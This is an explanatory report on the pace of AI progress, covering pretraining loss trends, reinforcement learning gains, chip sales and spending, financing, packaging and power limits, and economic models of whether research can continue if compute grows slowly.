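Anthropic's curve also turns downwards in 2026, but 机器之心's figures show a much milder change than the steep turn it describes. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.025 a year from there to Mythos Preview, and by 0.02 to 0.03 a year from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2. Anthropic's unreleased models show a clearer acceleration, with the loss falling from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, or about 0.052 a year. That is about three times the early pace, although three months is a short time to judge by.

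### Why did OpenAI's loss start falling faster?

OpenAI mostly credits its long-term investments. Others have suggested that the bend is partly an artefact, that several delayed gains arrived at once, or that AI systems are now speeding up the research.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the 2026 bend is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out data, and it changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each prediction harder, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. If OpenAI did not correct for this, GPT-4o improved on GPT-4 by more than the record shows, and the years before 2026 look too flat. But the tokenizer changed in 2024, so it can't explain a bend in 2026. Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model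 on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones with low values on this test. The bend is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

The idea that delayed gains arrived together has better support. A developer finds improvements in small experiments and builds them into a large model only when it pretrains a new one. OpenAI had reasons to delay a large pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a news article from October 2025, cites Epoch AI's finding that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Continuing the trend of earlier GPT models would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5, which he thought would have occupied around half of those GPUs for three months. OpenAI needed them to serve users and run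 experiments, and reinforcement learning offered gains with less compute. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to return to larger pretraining runs.

Comparing only OpenAI's most ambitious base models reduces the effect of the delay. The loss fell by about 0.018 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, so progress became nearly four times as fast, rather than seven times. The rest of the apparent speedup would then be due to timing, with small or reused base models hiding progress until 2026. If so, the pace since February should slow. OpenAI expects important new capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. At 0.156 a year, its unreleased model's successors would reach that range by about March 2027, so it will soon be possible to tell which explanation is right.

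AI help explains the start of the bend less well than it explains what has happened since. The first models on the steep part of the curve came out in early 2026, so their designs date from 2025, when AI agents contributed little to this kind of research. Only four of METR's 77 speedrun records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and METR judged none of the four ideas deep. One agent found a setting that the contest's code had silently ignored for months. METR later had six AI models try to improve on the 78th record, with a budget of up to $10,000 per run. The best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

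Developers now have much stronger models, and OpenAI says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest ones. METR spent about 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI itself caused much of the speedup. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks that a program can grade, which are the easiest kind for AI, so the gain on less clearly defined work may be smaller.

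### How much compute did the 2026 Claude models use?

Anthropic's loss fell even though the company kept its training runs fairly small. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. 机器之心 attributes this statement to an X post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, while IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* attributes it to Kaplan.

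According to the leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chips before Hopper, for 90 to 100 days. At a third of the A100's FP16 peak of 312 trillion operations a second, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A Claude model trained three years later with less than 10²⁶ FLOP therefore used at most about five times GPT-4's compute. If it had followed Epoch AI's trend of fourfold growth a year, it would have used about 64 times GPT-4's compute.

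The largest known training run of 2025 used far more compute than Anthropic's figure. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, split roughly equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figure may cover only pretraining, since Kaplan, as 机器之心 reports his argument, contrasts the FLOP of a single training run with the compute used for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If so, the fair comparison is with Grok 4's pretraining, at about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Claude models used less than two-fifths as much. If Anthropic's figure covers both stages, they used less than a fifth of Grok 4's total.

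Anthropic could hardly have lowered its loss so far on so little compute without better algorithms or data. On the illustrative scaling curve, with an exponent of 0.05 and no floor, going from Claude 1's loss of 0.313 to Fable 5.2's 0.237 would take about 260 times the compute. If Fable 5.2 is one of the models under 10²⁶ FLOP, and compute alone explained its lower loss, Claude 1 would have used less than 4 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A leading model of 2023 almost certainly used much more. A floor above zero would raise the required growth in compute, while a steeper curve would reduce it.

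Kaplan goes further and suggests that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10²⁶ FLOP. He adds that compute may still be the most important resource for AI research, since experiments need so much of it. His argument matters to lawmakers because California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

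### Reinforcement learning raises capability without lowering loss

All the measures so far cover only pretraining or very small models, so they leave out the gains from reinforcement learning. To show how large those gains are, Kaplan compares the losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
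|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. They predict text no better than GPT-4o, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher and o3 scores 22 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a much bigger base model, predicts text clearly better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude Sonnet gained more than 10 points in under a year with no visible change in how well it predicts text.

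Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so several finished models can share one loss. Measuring the finished model's loss instead would not help much, because reinforcement learning rewards any route to a correct answer, including one that no person would have written. A model must also guess each token immediately during the loss test, so a reasoning model cannot use its advantage, which comes from working through a problem first.

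Capability can still rise while loss barely changes. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in August, Anthropic's loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, while the capability score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. Loss can also improve faster than capability. According to 机器之心, METR found that since early 2026 the capability index had sped up much less than the improvement in OpenAI's loss. A given drop in loss therefore doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability score, at least while developers are also changing how much reinforcement learning they do.

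Reasoning models sped up progress on Epoch AI's index. Since the first one appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, which came out less than a year earlier. At 6 points a year, that gain would have taken more than three and a half years.

An efficiency estimate based on pretraining alone leaves this out, so it understates how quickly software has improved AI as a whole. But adding the full gain to the threefold yearly improvement would overstate progress, because reinforcement learning also needs compute. A reasoning model also uses more compute on every answer, since it writes many more tokens. If o3 matches a much larger base model that doesn't reason, answering questions uses up part of the compute saved in pretraining.

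Epoch AI also cautions that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute on each answer, and taught them to reason in writing, so the whole speedup can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined show faster progress from about that time. The exception is a measure it built from WeirdML, a programming test that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on this setup.

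## How much of AI's growth comes from better chips, more chips and better algorithms?

By the usual estimates, better chips provide about a fifth of the yearly growth in AI's effective compute, more chips about a quarter, and better algorithms the other 55%. At a company like Anthropic, whose spending on compute grows much faster than the industry's, better chips provide only about a seventh.

### How the sum works

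Effective compute is a product of three quantities, so its growth is also a product:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in speed per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Speed per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year, so spending on chips must have grown about 1.68-fold (2.5 / 1.49). Direct figures agree. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), both Nvidia's AI sales after the jump of 2023 and the capital spending of the largest cloud companies grow about 70% a year. With a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, the total is

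1.68 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 7.5.

The three growth rates multiply to give the total, so their logarithms add. Better chips, measured by speed per dollar, therefore account for 20% of the growth (ln 1.49 / ln 7.5, or 0.40 / 2.01). Effective compute doubles about 2.9 times a year, and 1.6 of those doublings come from algorithms, 0.75 from extra spending and 0.6 from better chips.

If chips stopped improving tomorrow and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow fivefold a year. After four years, developers would have about a fifth of the effective compute they would otherwise have. To make up the difference, spending on chips would have to grow 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold.

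These shares are rough. The 90% interval for speed per dollar is 1.36 to 1.66, and the 95% interval for algorithms is 1.8 to 5.3. Better chips could therefore account for anywhere from 12% of the growth, if chips improve slowly and algorithms quickly, to 34%, if the reverse is true. Algorithms could account for 39% to 65%.

The estimates also cover different years. The sales trend covers 2024 to mid-2026, the speed-per-dollar estimate covers 2023 to 2025, and the algorithm data cover 2012 to 2023. If algorithms have sped up in 2026, as the recent loss records suggest, their share of the growth is now larger. The threefold figure covers only pretraining, while the chips are also used to run models for users. The factors also affect one another, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

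### Five years of chip sales

Epoch AI's sales figures count H100-equivalents in 8-bit operations, while its speed-per-dollar series rates chips with 4-bit circuits higher. The quarterly estimates that Epoch AI published in January 2026 allow the same calculation in one unit. Across all the chipmakers it covers, chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 had the computing power of 1.4 million H100s and cost about $29 billion. A year later the figures were 3.9 million and $51 billion. Computing power rose 2.9-fold, spending 1.8-fold and speed per dollar 1.6-fold. Better chips supplied 46% of the growth in compute, close to the 44% that the longer trends imply.

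The contribution of more chips is best measured in money rather than in the number sold. Nvidia sold about 1.07 million AI chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 1.03 million a year later, but the second batch had 2.9 times the computing power. By unit count, all of that growth came from better chips. That count is misleading because a Blackwell chip costs about 50% more than an H100, and a quarter of the 2024 chips were H20s, a much slower model that Nvidia made for China.

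In 2023, by contrast, nearly all the growth in computing power came from buyers ordering more H100s. The total computing power of new chips grew roughly sixfold, while speed per dollar was rising only about 6% a year. H100 sales rose from about 57,000 in the first quarter to 422,000 in the last.

Epoch AI earlier estimated that new compute grew by a factor of 3.3 a year from 2022 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That average combines the 2023 surge with slower growth in the following years. Epoch AI also sees hints that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is too small to be statistically significant. It may be a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July 2026 quarter.

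The first signs after that quarter, such as Nvidia's nearly $20 billion of Rubin sales, suggest an increase. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom, which helps make them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose about 65%, and the average computing power per chip rose about 20%.

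All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 added up to about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as a year before. About 16 million of these were in service if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. These are estimates from financial reports and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives intervals that mostly extend about 1.5-fold either way from the central figure. The estimates are most certain for Nvidia and least certain for Amazon.

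The stock is the sum of past sales, so its growth follows sales growth with a delay. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will too, and 60% of it at any time will be less than a year old. If spending then stayed flat while speed per dollar rose 49% a year, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second.

### Developers that outgrow the industry

Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The table repeats the calculation for each company, using the same rates for chips and algorithms as before.

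| Yearly growth (share of the total) | Whole industry | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.7× (26%) | 3× (42%) | 4× (48%) |
| Speed per dollar | 1.5× (20%) | 1.5× (15%) | 1.5× (14%) |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× (55%) | 3× (42%) | 3× (38%) |
| Effective compute | 7.5× | 13× | 18× |

Both companies rent most of their chips, and rents do not always follow the price of new chips. OpenAI's published figures for the electrical capacity of its data centres allow a check. Capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold increase in two years, or about fourfold a year. If spending tripled each year, speed per dollar of rent rose about 1.3-fold a year, slightly less than it did for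 companies that buy their chips.

AI companies use some of their added chips to serve users and the rest to develop better models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving users, after giving research a larger share in 2024, so its research compute grew more slowly than its total compute.

A developer's computing power can grow faster than the industry's only if the developer takes a larger share of the industry's chips. At the end of 2025, developers still had plenty of room to do this. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's frontier lab and 0.6 million for xAI. The total of 6.1 million was probably less than half of what was running worldwide. The rest served smaller developers, open models, and uses such as choosing which posts and advertisements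 people see.

The room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's compute would run out quickly. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of that compute and quadruple their fleets each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest, they reach 80% in about three years.

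From then on, a developer's compute can't grow faster than the world's production of chips. For compute to keep growing fourfold a year, the whole industry's spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold a year (4 / 1.49). Epoch AI expects AI capital spending of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. Growing 2.7-fold a year, it would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. Even without that, it doesn't expect a sudden halt, because chips would keep improving and the stock of chips would keep growing.

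### Can buyers keep finding the money?

The largest buyers of AI chips already have capital spending about equal to their operating cash flow. Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If these trends continue, the two will be equal around the third quarter of 2026, or a quarter earlier or later depending on where the fit starts.

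If both trends continued, outside money would have to cover 28% of the five companies' capital spending one year after the lines meet, and 48% after two years.

On these trends, capital spending already exceeds cash from operations at Oracle and roughly equals it at Amazon. It would overtake cash from operations at Alphabet in early 2027, at Meta in late 2027 and at Microsoft in 2028. Consistent with this, Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, although cash from operations rose 30% (The Next Web, 2026). Alphabet and Meta have moved faster than the trends implied. Both had negative free cash flow by October 2026, according to The Next Web's article that month, *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*.

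All five companies report ample profits because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its working life. They can all raise money by borrowing or selling shares, and they have done so. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reports $255 billion of new debt and equity by June 2026, more than twice the total for all of 2025.

Younger companies have also found lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. A separate company borrows the money, buys the machines, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites. Epoch AI concludes that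 finance is unlikely to be the first constraint on the leading developers.

The terms of those loans suggest more caution. Broadcom has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the TPU debt if Anthropic stops paying, and lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of that $30 billion. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't cover, which is also repaid last. Google gives similar support for the data centres. Broadcom and Google both earn money from the AI boom, so a slump would weaken them at the same time as the borrower.

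The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck. It cites Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion and a McKinsey projection of 156 gigawatts of demand by 2030, which together imply a total cost of around $7 trillion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a lower figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, which would still total about $6 trillion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips and must first raise the money for them. Capital may well be the tightest limit for firms like these, which have no larger company such as Google or Broadcom to guarantee their debts.

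Lenders' confidence depends on revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 144% in the quarter before, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Even at 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, enough to keep pace with fourfold growth in compute spending.

### Packaging and memory

More spending leads to more chips only if factories can make them. An AI chip needs logic dies from an advanced production line, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging step that joins the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does most of this packaging, which it calls CoWoS.

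Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Most advanced logic goes into phones, laptops and other products, so AI companies can get more of it by outbidding those buyers. They already take nearly all the packaging and HBM, so AI chip output can grow only as fast as packaging capacity and HBM supply do.

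TSMC's packaging capacity grew 2.6-fold in 2024, from roughly 14,500 wafers a month to 37,500, and 1.9-fold in 2025, to 70,000. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, though part of that may be higher prices. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. HBM's share of the cost of AI chip components has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

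When suppliers can't keep up with demand, some of the extra spending goes to higher prices. Spending growth then looks healthy in the growth sum, but speed per dollar suffers, as happened with the memory in Rubin. Better design helps most if it gets more work out of each gigabyte of HBM and each packaged wafer.

### Where power is the limit

Sometimes the shortage is electricity. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A company with a fixed power connection can't gain computing power by buying more chips of the same kind. For that company,

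growth in compute = growth in power × growth in speed per watt.

Across whole data centres, speed per watt has grown 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year, according to three sets of data. OpenAI's electrical power rose 9.5-fold in two years and its computing power rose 17-fold, which implies 1.33-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that speed per watt in leading systems grew 1.34-fold a year while their electrical power doubled. Since 2024, the record electrical power of a single data centre has doubled every ten months and the record computing power every seven, which implies about 1.4-fold a year. Growth in computing power therefore came much more from added electrical power than from efficiency. If a developer could get no more electrical power, its computing power would grow 1.3-fold to 1.4-fold a year instead of roughly fourfold, once it had replaced its older chips at the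 usual pace.

A single upgrade can bring more than that. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data centre draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so a site with a 100-megawatt connection can run about 50 megawatts of chips.

| Chip | Rated power | Chips that fit | Arithmetic, H100 site = 1 | Agents served, H100 site = 1 | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 0.7 kW | 71,000 | 1 | 1 | $1.9 billion |
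| GB300 | 1.4 kW | 36,000 | 1.9 | about 12 | $1.5 billion |
| Rubin | 1.8 kW | 28,000 | 3.4 | about 21 | $1.7 to $1.9 billion |

The arithmetic column weights speed by the number of bits, and the agent column uses Epoch AI's index for agent work. Rubin gives 1.8 times as much arithmetic per watt as the GB300, but only about 4% more arithmetic per dollar if the highest estimates of rack prices are right. At those prices, Rubin is a large upgrade for buyers short of power but a poor one for buyers short of money. This may be why Nvidia can charge so much for it.

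### What old chips are worth

Owners mostly keep their old AI chips running when a new generation arrives, so new chips don't make the old ones obsolete. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifetime is controversial, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports that OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so they stay in its fleet for years.

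The clearest case is Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that xAI opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It briefly had more computing power than any other AI data centre. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, by then about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the newer Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on compute in all of 2025, though Epoch AI notes that the price may include a large premium.

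Owners keep old chips running because operating them costs little compared with buying them. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts including overheads, so its share of the operating cost is about $0.14 an hour. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or very roughly $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent in its fleet. Even if that rental price fell by 90%, an owner who had already paid for the chip would still earn a little by keeping it on.

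A shortage of power changes this, because the old chip uses power that a better one could use. Replacing H100s with Rubins would more than triple the site's computing capacity. An owner short of power should therefore replace old chips early, provided that Nvidia can deliver new ones.

Rents are a good test of how fast new chips devalue old ones, and in 2026 they rose. Epoch AI put the rise in the price of a GPU-hour at about 30% by May, and the one-year H100 contracts that SemiAnalysis tracks also became more expensive. If a dollar buys 49% more speed each year and chips are easy to get, the rent for an H100 should instead fall by about a third a year, because nobody would pay more for the same computing on an old chip than on a new one. According to the Fortune report, Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its third-quarter operating loss.

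Sales figures suggest this happened because developers who needed compute at once rented whatever was available, not because new chips are hardly better than old ones. Sales of new H100s and H200s fell from about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, while Blackwell sales rose sharply. Buyers who could choose a new chip chose the newer design, although Nvidia also contributed to the shift by switching its scarce packaging capacity to Blackwell.

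Rents are more likely high because demand has grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. They warn that the two growth rates are hard to compare directly.

Old chips lose importance mainly because new ones outnumber them. Epoch AI's estimates add up to more than 4 million Hopper-generation H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025, which made up about a fifth of all the computing power sold by then. Earlier generations of Nvidia chips fell below half of the total about four years after their introduction, according to Epoch AI. Hopper fell below half sooner because buyers spent so much more on Blackwell.

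## Can software progress continue if computing power grows slowly?

Software would probably keep improving if computing power grew slowly, but much more slowly than it does today. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. How much progress would slow depends on whether more or better research work can make up for limited computing power. Economists have tried to measure this and got opposite answers from the same data.

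### Where research compute goes

Most ideas for better algorithms fail, and researchers usually can't tell in advance which ones will. To test a new rule for adjusting weights, for example, a team trains one small model with the old rule and another with the new one, then compares their losses. If the new rule gives a lower loss, the team repeats the comparison on larger models, because an advantage at one size can vanish or grow at another. Developers also use research compute to generate synthetic training data and to train models they never release. The training run that produces the model customers use comes last.

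In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's figure is uncertain because about 40% of its final-run spending went on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%.

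These are shares of spending, and experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because jobs crash and GPUs sit idle between jobs. If a dollar spent on experiments bought half as many operations as a dollar spent on final runs, final runs would have used about 18% of OpenAI's research FLOP.

A developer short of chips therefore can't free up much computing power for experiments by training smaller final models. If OpenAI had cancelled every final run in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more money for everything else. Spending on compute is large even for the richest companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

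### The research production function

Economists describe research with the same kind of formula they use for factories:

Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r).

Y is research output, K is research compute, L is research labour, and a, which lies between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute. The exponent r determines how well one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is above 1, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits output.

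Suppose that a is 0.5, compute stays at 1, and a developer raises research labour from 1 to 10, perhaps by running many AI agents. With r = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and

Y = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1)^(−1) = 1 / 0.55 ≈ 1.8.

More labour can only shrink the second term towards zero, so output can never exceed 1 / 0.5 = 2. With r = 0.5, the elasticity is 2 and

Y = (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3.16)² ≈ 4.3.

In this case output keeps rising without limit.

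| Research labour, with compute fixed at 1 | Complements (r = −1) | In between (r = 0) | Substitutes (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

If researchers and computing power are complements, every idea has to wait for GPUs, so having ten times as many researchers mostly makes the wait longer. If they are substitutes, the extra researchers find ways to get the same answers with fewer GPU-hours.

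A ceiling on research output is not a ceiling on progress, because a laboratory with the same output every year still finds improvements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, connect the two with

yearly increase in A = θ × A^φ × Y^λ,

where A is algorithmic efficiency and θ is a constant. The exponent φ measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier or harder to find, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work.

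*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026; first released by METR in July) assumes that research staff, research compute and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year. If that pattern was steady, algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research output in the long run. To show the effect of slower compute growth, the table below gives the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that a developer would eventually settle at if its research labour kept tripling every year.

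| | Research compute triples each year | Research compute grows 1.49× a year | Research compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 3× | 1.5× | falls towards 1× |
| In between, equal weights | 3× | 2.1× | 1.7× |
| Substitutes | 3× | 3× | 3× |

The middle column shows a developer that spends the same amount on chips every year and gains only from their falling price. Progress continues even in the worst cell. If each unit of research output adds the same absolute amount of efficiency (φ = 0 and λ = 1), a developer whose research output stayed at today's level would have algorithms 2.1 times as efficient as today's after one year, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three. At the current pace, they would be 27 times as efficient after three years.

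### Opposite estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to find out which row of that table describes real laboratories. They collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, training compute and the rental price of GPUs. Their reasoning is that a company's purchases reveal how easily it can swap one input for the other. In symbols,

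ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w the wage, p the price of compute and σ the elasticity of substitution. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by using much more compute per person, σ is high.

This version gave an elasticity of 2.58. Taken literally, that means companies use about six times as much compute per person when wages double relative to the price of compute, so a shortage of chips would be easy to work around.

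The researchers then changed one assumption to reflect that useful experiments may have to grow as models do. In that case, a laboratory needs a certain number of tests near the size of its largest model, whatever the price of a FLOP. When they measured research compute as the number of these frontier-size tests a laboratory could run, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

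The two results differ because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. As a hypothetical example, if the price of a FLOP halved while the largest training run grew tenfold, a full-size test would cost five times as much. Over the period, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If they were buying compute itself, they were spending more on something that was getting cheaper, as buyers do when it can replace something else. If they were buying full-size tests, they were spending more on something whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without it.

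The second estimate has a serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Dividing research compute by training compute then gives the same number of frontier-size tests for every company in every year. Because this input never varies, the data give little evidence of how companies trade it off, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong". Denain and Wu's figures also imply a very different ratio for OpenAI in the same year, about nine dollars of other research compute for each dollar spent on final runs. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

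The first estimate is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu report that compute and labour come out as substitutes in every variant they tried. But when compute prices are calculated differently, the elasticity is 0.89, slightly below the dividing line of 1. With data from 2020 onwards it is 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. All the data also come from a period when human staff did nearly all the research and their numbers grew a few-fold a year, so they are weak evidence about a laboratory that can suddenly run a million AI researchers.

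The study shows that the answer depends on how large the experiments must be. A shortage of computing power is a minor obstacle if researchers can learn what they need from small tests, but it is close to a hard limit on software progress if the tests must grow along with the largest models.

### How much computing did past inventions take?

The compute used for past discoveries provides more direct evidence. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used to pretrain two leading open model families, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it adds up the compute used in the original publication's experiments.

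About half of the innovations would have needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight or fewer H100s. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia chips from 2016. A single H100, running at the speed Meta reported for Llama 4 Behemoth, could repeat them all in a little over a day.

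A quarter of the innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they do the same calculation faster and researchers can confirm that the result is identical without training a model. They can still require many chips at once. ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model over many GPUs, used negligible compute but ran on hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Researchers have made many important discoveries with little compute. Among innovations that used a meaningful amount, however, the amount has grown about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval: 1.9 to 3.4), or about 41-fold over four years. At recent rates, a dollar spent on chips buys only about five times as much speed after four years, so a developer would have to spend about eight times as much per discovery to stay on the trend. Barnett expects the median amount to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, roughly a month's work for 1,000 H100s. A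 large company could easily afford that, but it is far beyond the means of most universities.

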